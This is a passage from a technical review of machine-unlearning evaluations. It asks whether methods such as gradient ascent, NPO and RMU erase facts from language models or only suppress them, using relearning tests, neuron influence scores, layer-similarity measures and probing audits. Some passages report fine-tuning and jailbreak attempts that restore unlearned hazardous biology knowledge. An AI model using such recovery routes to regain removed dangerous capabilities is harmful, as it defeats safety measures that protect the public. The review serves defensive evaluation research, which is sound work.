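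Researchers could combine these designs in a direct test. They would teach a language model a few hundred invented, unrelated facts and keep a control copy that was never trained on them. They would then unlearn the facts and train a BatchTopK crosscoder on text that mentions them often, at one layer before the intervention and several after it. For each fact, they would check the unlearned model by itself and record whether the fact's latents had survived. Then they would retrain both the unlearned model and the control copy on half of the facts and test them on the other half. If facts with missing latents recovered as readily as facts with surviving ones, a missing latent would not be evidence of erasure. If they recovered no better than in the control copy, while the others did recover, the crosscoder would have correctly identified the erased facts.

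Finding a latent for each fact would be hard because most latents represent something broader. RMU may also be the wrong method for this test. If one vector hides all the facts, a little retraining on any of them could remove the vector and restore them all at once, leaving no differences between facts for the latents to predict. An unlearning method that weakens facts to different degrees would allow a better test.

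## Neurons that promote and neurons that inhibit a forgotten answer

A dictionary rarely has a separate latent for one fact, which makes it hard to track a single forgotten answer through unlearning. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how much each of the model's own neurons raises or lowers the probability of the forgotten answer, before and after unlearning. Superposition makes it hard to tell what a neuron represents, but this comparison requires only the neuron's effect on the answer.

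They conclude that common unlearning methods leave most of the neurons that promote the answer in place and create *spurious unlearning neurons*, their term for neurons that inhibit the answer. To test this explanation, they built an unlearning method that discourages such neurons.

### Positive and negative influence

A neuron here is one number in the output of an attention or feed-forward matrix. For a question $x$ with correct answer $y$, the influence of neuron $i$ at token $k$ is

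$$A_{i,k}=h_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_{i,k}},$$

where $h_{i,k}$ is the neuron's activation. The derivative is the rate at which the answer's probability rises with the activation, so the product estimates how much probability the neuron currently contributes. A positive value means that the neuron promotes the answer, and a negative value that it inhibits it.

Each neuron has one value per token. Yang and colleagues keep the highest value to measure promotion and the lowest to measure inhibition. They then average the change over the $n$ questions in the forget set:

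$$D_i^+=\frac1n\sum_{\text{forget}}\Big(\max_k A^{\text{bef}}_{i,k}-\max_k A^{\text{aft}}_{i,k}\Big),\qquad D_i^-=\frac1n\sum_{\text{forget}}\Big(\min_k A^{\text{bef}}_{i,k}-\min_k A^{\text{aft}}_{i,k}\Big).$$

In a made-up example, a neuron whose highest influence falls from 0.4 to 0.1 has a $D^+$ of 0.3, and one whose lowest influence falls from $-0.05$ to $-0.6$ has a $D^-$ of 0.55. Yang and colleagues set negative results to zero, rank the neurons separately by each measure, and add up the values of the top neurons in each ranking.

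A fall in positive influence suggests erasure, because the neurons that used to promote the answer no longer do so. If negative influence rises instead, that suggests suppression, since the promoting neurons may be intact but outweighed by neurons that inhibit the answer. In that case, the answer should return if later training weakens the inhibiting neurons.

In most of the unlearned models, negative influence rose far more than positive influence fell. Yang and colleagues looked more closely at *gradient difference* (GD), which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. In the GD model, positive influence fell only in the last layers, and negative influence grew mainly in the attention queries and keys, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones.

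### What came back after retraining

The experiments use two small chat models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. The main benchmark comes from *FaithUn* (2025) and has 664 questions about 200 celebrities, whom the models already know from ordinary training. The forget set is 5% of the questions, or about 33. Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning when accuracy on three-option versions of the questions fell to 33%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

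Yang and colleagues compared their own method, SSIUU, with gradient ascent, GD, NPO, RMU and two others, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and KLUE. DPO trains the model to prefer "I can't answer the question" to the correct answer. KLUE, which also comes from *FaithUn*, updates only the 10% of feed-forward neurons that it identifies with the forgotten knowledge.

They then retrained each model on 10% or 30% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the rest. In a separate test, they retrained each model on 1,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. They tried three learning rates, took the highest accuracy reached, and averaged it over three runs.

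| Method | Llama, 10% | Llama, 30% | Llama, harmless | Qwen, 10% | Qwen, 30% | Qwen, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% | 52.6% | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| GD | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 42.9% | 23.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 46.7% | 15.3% | 47.6% | 58.8% | 36.4% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 47.9% | 18.2% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% | 42.1% | 46.7% | 23.8% |
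| KLUE | 57.1% | 63.0% | 28.3% | 33.3% | 47.9% | 22.7% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 29.4% | 13.0% |

Every method starts from 0% only because Yang and colleagues excluded the questions that the unlearned model still answered correctly, which might have been lucky guesses. A model that had lost the facts and started guessing again after retraining would score about 33%, so only a score well above that suggests recovery. After retraining on 10% of the questions, gradient ascent, GD, RMU and KLUE reach that level on Llama, but DPO and NPO don't.

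By this standard, the harmless test shows much less than Yang and colleagues claim. They write that forgotten knowledge returns in most models even after harmless retraining, but only the Qwen model unlearned with gradient ascent scores clearly above guessing. Unlearning had also cut that model's accuracy on celebrity questions it should still have been able to answer from 74.8% to 36.2%, so the Alpaca examples may have repaired its general ability to answer questions. The model probably still stored the forgotten facts, since general instructions are unlikely to have taught it so many of them.

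There are few questions. A score of 68.42% is consistent with 13 correct answers out of 19, so one question changes the score by about five percentage points. Gradient ascent and SSIUU differ by about ten questions on Llama, while NPO and SSIUU differ by less than one.

TOFU gives better evidence of recovery because its authors are invented, so the model can't know about them from anywhere else. Yang and colleagues taught Llama all 4,000 question-answer pairs, then made it forget 40 of them. They scored answers by ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the same order. Before unlearning, the model scored 90.4. Answers from unrelated questions score about 19.7.

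After retraining on 10% of the forget set (four questions), the DPO model went from 19.6 to 87.4 and the RMU model from 14.0 to 88.0. Four answers can't contain nearly all the wording of the other 36, so both models must still have stored it. One would expect this result for RMU if a little training removes its added vector. Gradient ascent reached 48.7, GD 45.4, KLUE 43.7 and SSIUU 31.8. These middling scores are harder to interpret because TOFU has about 20 questions per author, so the retraining answers may supply names and phrases that recur in the test answers. NPO has no result because the model collapsed. Harmless retraining left every method between 20 and 27, close to the score of unrelated answers.

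### Penalising new inhibition

SSIUU, short for Suppressing Spurious Unlearning Neurons for Robust Unlearning, adds one term to the GD loss. At training step $t$ the model minimises

$$L=L_{\text{GD}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{forget}}\sum_{i\in I^-}\big(A_i^{t-1}-A_i^{t}\big)^2,$$

where $I^-$ contains everything that currently has a negative influence on the forgotten answers. To save compute, the method calculates influence for individual weights, multiplying each weight by its gradient, rather than for activations.

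Gradient difference can lower an answer's probability by strengthening the neurons that inhibit it or by weakening those that promote it. The penalty discourages the first method but not the second. It also discourages removing inhibition that existed before unlearning, since the model may need it for ordinary language.

Yang and colleagues describe the penalty as holding negative influence at its original level, but the formula compares each step only with the one before. An influence that goes from 0 to $-1$ in a single step produces a squared change of 1, while the squared changes over 100 equal steps total only 0.01. So the penalty slows the growth of inhibition but doesn't firmly limit it.

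This experiment is more informative than a correlation between inhibition and recovery, which could have many causes. SSIUU only adds a penalty to GD, so GD serves as its control, and both reach the same forgetting threshold. With the penalty, accuracy after retraining on 10% of the questions dropped from 48.1% to 14.8% on Llama and from 27.8% to 4.8% on Qwen. General damage doesn't explain the drop, because SSIUU kept more of the other celebrity knowledge than GD did on both models (84.7% against 81.0% on Llama, and 75.9% against 62.1% on Qwen). When the penalty weight $\lambda$ was a tenth of the chosen value, forgotten answers still came back easily, and at ten times the chosen value the model began to lose facts it should have kept.

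The experiment doesn't show that the penalty works by preventing inhibition, though, because holding many weights' influence steady also changes training in other ways. A useful control would apply an equally strong penalty to randomly chosen weights, or to weights with positive influence, but Yang and colleagues don't report one. The RMU variant that ignores the principal directions also illustrates that resistance to retraining isn't the same as erasure.

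Yang and colleagues found separate evidence that GD suppresses answers. They used the *logit lens*, which converts a middle layer's activations into word scores, to check whether the correct answer outscored a random wrong one. With random guessing, it would do so 50% of the time. After GD, it did so only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. A model that had lost the answers shouldn't be wrong so consistently, so those layers probably still have information about which answer is correct and use it to lower that answer's score. After SSIUU, the figure was near 50%, which is consistent with erasure, but also with the information remaining in a form the logit lens can't read.

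### How the answer's probability distorts the measure

The influence formula uses the gradient of a probability, and that gradient depends on how probable the answer already is. Suppose the answer is a single token with a score $z$ relative to the alternatives, so that $P=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Then

$$A_{i,k}=P(1-P)\;h_{i,k}\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_{i,k}}.$$

The factor $P(1-P)$ is close to zero when the probability $P$ that the model assigns to the answer is close to 0 or 1. In an invented example, one neuron contributes $+2$ to the score and another contributes $-1$, and unlearning lowers the score without changing either contribution.

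| Probability of the answer | Promoter's influence | Inhibitor's influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, before unlearning | 0.020 | $-0.010$ |
| 0.30, after mild unlearning | 0.420 | $-0.210$ |
| 0.001, after strong unlearning | 0.002 | $-0.001$ |

Neither neuron's contribution to the score has changed, even though the result looks like pure suppression after mild unlearning ($D^+$ is zero and $D^-$ is 0.20) and pure erasure after strong unlearning ($D^+$ is 0.018 and $D^-$ is zero).

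Yang and colleagues were surprised to find that GD also increased positive influence, which they attribute to competition between promoters and inhibitors. The same pattern would appear if the answers' probabilities fell from near certainty to a middling value. They don't report these probabilities, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

Other work on attribution has found this problem at both extremes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, describes a feature that accounts for 0.993 of a model's output but has a gradient of only 0.034, so multiplying activation by gradient makes it look almost irrelevant. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) studied a GPT-2 model with two attention heads known to lower the probability of a correct name. When that probability was already 0.0005, measuring changes in probability revealed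 neither head, since a probability can't fall below zero. Measuring the difference between the scores of the right and wrong names still worked. If unlearning drives an answer's probability this low, Yang and colleagues' measure will understate inhibition, which would make their finding conservative. A score difference would be better for comparing models with very different answer probabilities.

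The calculation of $D^+$ corrects for one kind of exaggeration, *over-unlearning*, in which a promoter turns into an inhibitor. If a neuron's influence goes from 0.4 to $-0.5$, $D^+$ would be 0.9 without the correction. The correction replaces the negative value with zero, so $D^+$ is 0.4 and only the lost promotion counts as erasure. $D^-$ has no matching correction. On a single token, it would be 0.9, so the fall from 0.4 to zero would count as both erasure and suppression. This may matter little in practice, because most neurons probably have at least one token where their influence is already zero or negative.

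The correction also means that a neuron's $D^+$ can't exceed the positive influence it started with, whereas $D^-$ has no such limit. In the example above, the promoter's $D^+$ can be at most 0.020. A larger total for $D^-$ is therefore partly a result of how the two are calculated, and doesn't by itself show that the promoters survived. The fraction of the original positive influence that remains would be more informative.

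Most of the spurious neurons turned up in attention queries and keys, where gradients are least reliable. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) checked gradient estimates by replacing activations and running the model again. The gradients missed many important queries and keys, because an attention weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change in the query or key. Unlearning could move a weight out of that range, and gradients would then detect an old influence they had previously missed. Kramár and colleagues recommend using gradients only to make a shortlist, then testing the shortlisted components directly. Yang and colleagues don't report the equivalent test for an unlearned model, which would be to silence the spurious neurons and see whether the answer returns without retraining.

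A promoting neuron that survives unlearning also doesn't prove that the model stores the fact. Every model gives some probability to any answer, so even a model that never learned the fact has neurons that raise the answer's probability. *FaithUn* uses the same attribution method and warns that its scores can include neurons that merely affect the answer's probability, regardless of what the question means. As with dictionary features, the test needs a comparison model that lacks the knowledge. Yang and colleagues don't use the one available with TOFU, which is Llama before it learned about the invented authors.

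### Whether internal change predicts recovery

If the measure tracks how well a method hides knowledge, it should rank the methods by how much knowledge later returns. Yang and colleagues come closest to testing this by correlating the neurons' influences before and after retraining on 10% of the forget set. The correlation was 0.73 for gradient ascent, 0.87 for NPO and 0.99 for SSIUU, and gradient ascent recovered the most knowledge on Llama. But GD had about the same correlation as NPO, even though 48% of GD's answers came back and only 18% of NPO's did. Yang and colleagues point out that GD's influences varied more.

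This correlation measures what retraining changed, so even a perfect ranking by it would not be a prediction. A prediction would have to use $D^+$ and $D^-$ from before the retraining, and the paper doesn't report how well those rank the methods. The order of the methods also varies. With 10% of the forget set, DPO was among the most resistant methods on Llama's celebrity questions but recovered almost completely on TOFU.

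Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found similar instability using a different internal measure. They measured how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of the model's error on a text to each weight. Across 12 unlearning methods and four models, methods whose outputs showed equal forgetting often differed greatly internally, and the same method changed different models in different ways. They treat a large shift on the forget set as evidence that the model changed, not proof that the knowledge is gone.

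## Relearning and probing tests on unlearned language models

We can use an internal measure to tell erasure from suppression only if its results match what the unlearned model later recovers. Researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence about recovery in language models, mostly by briefly retraining them. Their tests vary in how well they separate recovering old knowledge from learning it again, and few include measurements of what happened inside the model.

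### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Early relearning tests counted the training steps an unlearned model needed to regain its old accuracy. Deeb and Roger pointed out in 2024 that this count has no reliable baseline, since nobody knows how many steps would indicate erasure. Their held-out design avoids the problem by testing the model only on facts that were not in the retraining data.

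The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and four sets of questions: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, WMDP with overlapping questions removed, and the birth years of invented people. The model knew the first three from its original training and learned the birth years through fine-tuning. The researchers unlearned each set with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers. They then retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on another 157.

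The recovery rate is the unlearned model's held-out score after retraining divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. For facts from the original training, it was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Guessing inflates this ratio. If the original model scored a hypothetical 80% on four-option questions, an unlearned model that had recovered nothing would score 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 31%. In this example, a rate of 88% would still mean that about 83% of the accuracy above chance had returned.

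The design relies on the two groups of facts being independent. For the birth years, Deeb and Roger checked this by retraining a model that had never learned any of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the held-out years, not far above chance. The same check on the other sets would have required a model that had never learned those facts. But the birth years are also the least realistic case. Their results suggest that facts learned in a separate round of fine-tuning are harder to recover after unlearning. Benchmarks like TOFU use such facts, so they may make unlearning methods look more thorough than they are.

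Deeb and Roger also tried the design on a model that certainly still contained the facts. They taught it the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, so unlearning did not change the weights trained on the facts. Accuracy on the forgotten years fell to 32%, and retraining brought it back to 92%. A crosscoder in the first half of this model would find no difference, but one near the output might show the relevant features as lost.

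Recovery can also fail if a method hides each fact separately, as Deeb and Roger warned. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) found a similar effect in a tiny transformer that learned which tokens follow which. After ordinary unlearning of two groups of token pairs, relearning either group raised accuracy on the other by 0.43 on average. After layered unlearning, which aims to suppress each group separately, the gain was 0.17. The paper attributes this to the two groups having independent inhibitors, so that removing one left the other in place.

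### When the test teaches the answer

Retraining may also add knowledge the model didn't have. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* tested this with Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, so it can't have been trained on TOFU's invented authors. After fine-tuning on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the authors, the model did significantly better on held-out questions about others. The paper attributes the gain to spurious correlations in TOFU. The model may also have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, or what correct options tend to look like. In either case, the same gain in an unlearned model would look like recovered knowledge.

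A prompt that researchers optimise to restore an unlearned model's answers could, in principle, contain those answers itself. By the paper's estimate, a 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, while the answers needed to score 55% on the hazardous biology questions amount to about 1,430 bits. In one check, the researchers used a model that had memorised the test to help find a prompt that raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

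Testing on facts independent of the retraining data answers this objection best, because the model can't have learned the answers from retraining. Retraining on very little data also helps, because a few examples can't contain the answers to a large test. The paper cites an RMU version of Zephyr-7B that was retrained on five retain-set examples. Its score on a hazardous biology test of more than a thousand questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

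Retraining can restore unlearned knowledge even when the data isn't closely related to the forgotten subject. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, retrained unlearned models on loosely related public text. Medical articles made one model output harmful knowledge about bioweapons, and general wiki information about the Harry Potter books restored passages that a model had memorised word for word. The Harry Potter result is stronger evidence of suppression, because medical articles overlap with other biology, but a summary of a novel doesn't contain its exact wording. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the performance that models had lost, including models unlearned with RMU.

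*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that shared sentence structure matters more for relearning than shared topic, which had seemed to explain Hu and colleagues' results. Forget sets often repeat a few rigid sentence patterns. If unlearning suppresses the pattern along with the content, retraining on harmless sentences of the same form could lift the suppression. The paper reports that breaking up the patterns in the forget set consistently reduced this kind of recovery. Similarly, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when they had the same format as the unlearning data. A model may therefore fail to recover because the retraining text had a different form from the unlearning data. When comparing features, the decisive change might be in a latent for the form of a question, with the latents for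 its subject unchanged.

Unlike most relearning tests, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) includes a control model that was fully retrained without the forgotten material. The forgotten skills were Korean in one experiment and multiplication and division in another. Models relearned these skills quickly after ordinary unlearning. The researchers then trained a student, a new network with random starting weights, to imitate an unlearned model's outputs. The student behaved like the unlearned model but relearned substantially more slowly. Since the student copied only behaviour, the difference in speed must come from something left in the unlearned model's weights.

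### Measuring how far whole layers move

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, followed the model's internal state from unlearning through relearning, which none of the tests above did. Their measures summarise a whole layer at a time. They worked mostly with Yi-6B, using forget sets drawn from scientific abstracts and computer code, and Qwen-2.5-7B, using forget sets drawn from mathematics problems. They unlearned either one batch of data or up to 100 batches in sequence, the latter to imitate repeated deletion requests.

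Two of their measures use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. *PCA similarity* is the cosine between the first such direction before unlearning and the first one after it. *PCA shift* measures how far the average activation has moved in the plane of the original model's first two directions. If $\Delta_1(i)$ and $\Delta_2(i)$ are the movements along those directions at layer $i$, the *mean PCA distance* over $L$ layers is

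$$D=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{\Delta_1(i)^2+\Delta_2(i)^2}.$$

For example, if the average moves by 3 along the first direction and 4 along the second, that layer contributes a distance of 5.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares relations between inputs. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations on the same inputs, with each model's average subtracted. The matrices $K_X=XX^\top$ and $K_Y=YY^\top$ then record how similar each pair of inputs looks to each model, and

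$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\text{Tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\sqrt{\text{Tr}(K_X^2)\,\text{Tr}(K_Y^2)}}.$$

The value is 1 if both models have the same pattern of similarities and near 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

The fourth measure is the *Fisher information* of each weight. For a weight $w_i$, this is the average of $(\partial\log p(y\mid x)/\partial w_i)^2$, which is large if a small change in the weight strongly affects the model's predictions. Xu and colleagues plot the values for each layer as a histogram. If the whole histogram shifts towards zero, the predictions have become less sensitive to that layer's weights.

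### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues sort the results by two properties. Forgetting is *catastrophic* if accuracy on the retain set falls sharply along with accuracy on the forget set. It is *reversible* if brief retraining almost restores forget-set accuracy. They set no exact thresholds for either.

A single unlearning request caused reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting in Yi-6B. Gradient ascent lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to 58–65%, depending on the learning rate, and relearning restored most of the lost accuracy. PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer. After 100 requests, the outcome depended on the learning rate.

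| Learning rate | Forget accuracy: unlearned, relearned | Retain accuracy: unlearned, relearned | Mean PCA distance: unlearned, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 16.8%, 80.8% | 14.4%, 65.2% | 9.6, 2.1 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1%, 80.0% | 6.2%, 65.0% | 11.5, 1.4 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0%, 2.1% | 0.0%, 1.8% | 133.2, 104.6 |

The original retain accuracy was 65.5%, so forgetting was catastrophic in all three runs, but it was reversible in only the first two. The distance before relearning clearly separates the reversible runs from the irreversible one, and the 95% confidence intervals across four random seeds don't overlap. At the highest learning rate, CKA also fell and stayed low, and the Fisher histogram stayed shifted after relearning.

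The irreversible run is a poor example of erasure, though, because it ruined the model. Even after relearning, the model solved none of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 39.6% originally, and it scored at chance on a five-option common-sense test. The activations had moved almost as far on retain-set text (121.5) as on forget-set text (133.2). The distance they moved predicted here whether the model would work again.

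Across models and methods, the distance is a much less reliable guide.

| Model and method | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Forget accuracy: unlearned, relearned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO, high learning rate | 1.3 | 20.6%, 43.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent, moderate rate | 2.6 | 0.0%, 77.2% |
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent, moderate rate | 31.7 | 0.0%, 79.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent, high rate | 33.9 | 0.0%, 0.2% |
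| Yi-6B, RMU, high rate | 40.3 | 2.3%, 45.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent, moderate rate | 40.4 | 48.4%, 77.0% |

Some of this disorder arises because the formula doesn't divide by the normal size of a model's activations, so a model with larger activations gets larger distances. But the first two rows come from the same model, and the version that moved less recovered less. Xu and colleagues claim only that the measures predict recovery under a fixed relearning protocol, and the evidence is best when the method and model also stay the same.

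### How much of the recovery was memory

The relearning runs in these tables don't rule out that retraining added information, because Xu and colleagues generally retrained and tested the model on the same forget set. Some models scored higher after relearning than the original model. One that had unlearned with a variant of NPO reached 83.8%, nearly five points higher. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning sharpens the model's representations. A simpler explanation is that the extra training taught the model more of the forget set. Giving the original model the same extra training, as Deeb and Roger did, would help distinguish these explanations.

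Xu and colleagues' comparison of different retraining texts is more informative. They used a Yi-6B model whose forget-set accuracy had dropped to zero after gradient ascent on 100 unlearning requests.

| Amount of text, relative to the forget set | Forget-set text | Retain-set text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
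| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on unrelated text can't have taught the model the forgotten abstracts, but it could have restored the general language ability that unlearning had also destroyed. Accuracy on running text presumably means the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, and a competent model predicts many tokens correctly in an abstract it has never read. Without a comparison to a model that never trained on the forget set, we can't tell how much of the 65.7% came from memory.

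Xu and colleagues also tried to recover the same model's knowledge without retraining it. Rephrasing the prompts, using a jailbreak, adding examples to the prompt and reducing the numerical precision of the weights all left accuracy at 0.03% or less. Relearning restored almost the original accuracy, so someone who had tried only the other methods would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost everything.

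One reported case appears to show irreversible forgetting without a general collapse. It used WAGLE, a method that restricts gradient difference to the most influential weights. After 50 unlearning requests, retraining on retain-set text raised Yi-6B's forget accuracy only from 37.8% to 46.9%. In a second run with a higher unlearning rate, retraining on unrelated text raised it from 27.8% to 31.5%. Retain accuracy before relearning was 55.9% in the first run and 51.4% in the second, so the damage to other knowledge was not small.

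The WAGLE models may have recovered little because they were retrained on little text. These runs used as much text as 25 and 50 requests contain, which corresponds to 25% and 50% in the table above if requests were of similar size throughout. The gradient ascent model eventually recovered, but it had regained less than 12% after 30% of the retain-set text and between 7% and 39% after 30% to 60% of the unrelated text. The WAGLE models' final scores are not unusually low by comparison. Xu and colleagues call the forgetting only "seemingly" irreversible, and they excluded forget-set text from these runs, although 10% of it had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments.

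### Changes that a whole-layer measure misses

CKA can stay almost perfect when a model loses a feature. Suppose that a layer's activations vary along uncorrelated directions with variances $\lambda_i$, and unlearning deletes direction $j$ completely. Substituting this into the definition gives

$$\text{CKA}=\sqrt{1-\frac{\lambda_j^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}.$$

If the lost direction has a hundredth of the variance of the strongest one, CKA is still above 0.9999. A feature for one family of viruses, which is zero on most text, could easily have that little variance. The mean PCA distance has the same limitation. A feature of strength 3 that fires on 1% of tokens adds only 0.03 to the average activation, and the distance includes only the part of that change that lies in the plane of the two main directions.

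These measures can also miss an added vector. If unlearning adds exactly the same vector to the layer's activations for every forget-set input, as RMU approximately does, CKA on the forget set stays at 1 at that layer, because CKA subtracts the average activation and so removes the vector. The PCA distance detects only the part of the vector that lies in the PCA plane. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 100 typically moves the average by about 2 in any fixed plane. CKA also ignores rotations, so it would stay at 1 if every feature moved to a new direction while keeping its relations to the others.

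A good dictionary could do better in all these cases, since it could show the lost latent, a new latent for the added vector, or an angle between two decoder vectors. It could also make separate predictions for separate concepts, whereas a whole-layer measure gives one number for the whole forget set and can at most predict average recovery. But the dictionary needs a latent for the concept, while whole-layer measures don't, and they also include the activity that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. Xu and colleagues didn't train dictionaries on these models, so their data can't show whether features would have predicted recovery better.

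### Where the weights changed

Xu and colleagues explain reversibility by how unlearning spreads through the network. They write the change in the output as a sum of terms that each involve a change to one layer's weights, plus terms that combine changes to several layers. When the changes are small, the single-layer terms dominate, and a slight disturbance near the output can severely reduce accuracy while earlier layers stay intact. Large changes in many layers compound. This account is an intuition about the size of the weight changes and can't be used to tell whether a particular fact survived.

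The size of the weight change alone may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) starts from the Euclidean distance between the original and unlearned weights, $\|\theta_u-\theta_0\|_2$, which other work had used to predict resistance to relearning. Two updates can be the same size even if one changes the weights that matter most for the forget set and the other changes weights that have little to do with it. The paper therefore proposes a score for how strongly an update concentrates on weights critical for the forget set while avoiding those critical for the retain set. Its argument for looking at which weights an update changes also supports looking at individual features.

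Ataee and Triantafillou ran a relearning test on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. They also measured how much unlearning had changed the weights' sensitivity on forget-set text. Versions with a larger change recovered more, with a rank correlation of 0.65, which at first seems to contradict Xu and colleagues. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points, and the one unlearned with a variant, Adaptive RMU, regained 30.

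The two results are consistent given the models in each set. Some of the 11 versions had hardly unlearned anything, so they showed little change and had little to regain. Others had collapsed and recovered little even though they had changed. Ataee and Triantafillou identify the collapsed models by a large change in sensitivity on general text as well. Most of Xu and colleagues' high-distance models had collapsed. Low recovery is therefore evidence of erasure only if the model still works on other material, and any feature comparison would need the same check.

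### What an audit in bits measures

A probing audit ranks the methods in a different order from some relearning tests. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained linear probes to tell from a model's activations whether an input belonged to the forget set. Let $Y$ be 1 if it did and 0 otherwise, and let $B$ and $U$ be the final-layer activations of the original and the unlearned model. The audit divides the information that each model's activations give about $Y$ into a part that both models share and a part unique to one of them:

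$$I(Y;B)=I_{\text{only }B}+I_{\text{shared}},\qquad I(Y;U)=I_{\text{only }U}+I_{\text{shared}}.$$

Goel and colleagues call the shared part *residual knowledge* and the part found only in the original model *unlearned knowledge*. To estimate the shared part, they train one probe on each model and penalise disagreement between the two. They subtract the probes' average cross-entropy loss from the initial uncertainty about $Y$.

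That uncertainty is one bit if half of the inputs belong to the forget set. Two probes that always agreed, always had the same confidence and were right 86% of the time would then give about 0.41 bits, compared with about 0.08 bits at 67% accuracy and about 0.002 bits at 53%. The table has the results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. The last row is the sum of the two rows above it.

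| | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO | SimNPO | RMU | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual knowledge (bits) | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| Unlearned knowledge (bits) | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.81 | not given |
| Sum | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.89 | |

SimNPO is a variant of NPO. The retrained reference's value of nearly zero is a useful control because it shows that the audit doesn't find shared information in every pair of models. But the bits measure information about membership in the forget set, not whether the model knows an author's birthplace or a book's title. A model could store every biography even if its final layer carried no information about which questions were in the forget set. Membership signals can also return without the knowledge. In Xu and colleagues' ruined Yi-6B model, the score on a membership test based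 on output probabilities rose above its original value after relearning, although the model predicted only 2.1% of the forget set correctly.

RMU's low value could also occur if the knowledge is only hidden. Probes read only activations, and RMU's added vector may make the final layer's activations very different from the original model's even if the stored facts are intact. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, for example, RMU at a moderate learning rate lowered Yi-6B's forget accuracy to 22.1%, and relearning raised it to 78.5%.

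The value of 0.08 is also surprising because, if RMU marks forget-set text with a large vector, membership should be easy to read from the unlearned model. Membership was also readable from the original model, so the shared information should be high. Goel and colleagues report that separate linear probes could detect membership after every major unlearning method they tried. Their estimate of the shared information is a lower bound, so the low value may mean that training failed to find two probes that agreed.

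The sums in the table also suggest estimation error. By the first equation above, residual and unlearned knowledge add up to $I(Y;B)$, which depends only on the original model, so the sum should be the same for every method. But it varies by 0.26 bits, not much less than the 0.33-bit difference between gradient ascent and RMU.

Goel and colleagues find that residual knowledge correlates with the success of fine-tuning attacks, at between 0.60 and 0.71 in three model families, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard membership test. Correlations of this size allow large exceptions, and RMU may be one. In Yang and colleagues' TOFU test with a smaller Llama model, retraining restored far more of the unlearned knowledge after RMU than after gradient ascent, the reverse of the two methods' order in the audit.

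## Image classifiers whose forgotten class is restored through sparse features

The relearning and probing tests on language models measured recovery but didn't track individual features. *Suppression or Deletion*, by Jang, Lee and colleagues, does both in image classifiers. It uses the latents of a sparse autoencoder to restore a forgotten class without retraining, and concludes that most unlearning methods only suppress the class. The recoveries are large, but the way the test produces them makes that conclusion much less certain.

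### Finding a class's latents and writing them back

The classifier is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts an image into patches and passes a vector for each patch through 12 layers. It was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and, separately, on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The class to forget was birds in CIFAR-10 and gas pumps in ImageNette.

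They first look for latents that respond to the class. After discarding latents that never fire or always fire, they score the rest by

$$F_1=\frac{2pr}{p+r},$$

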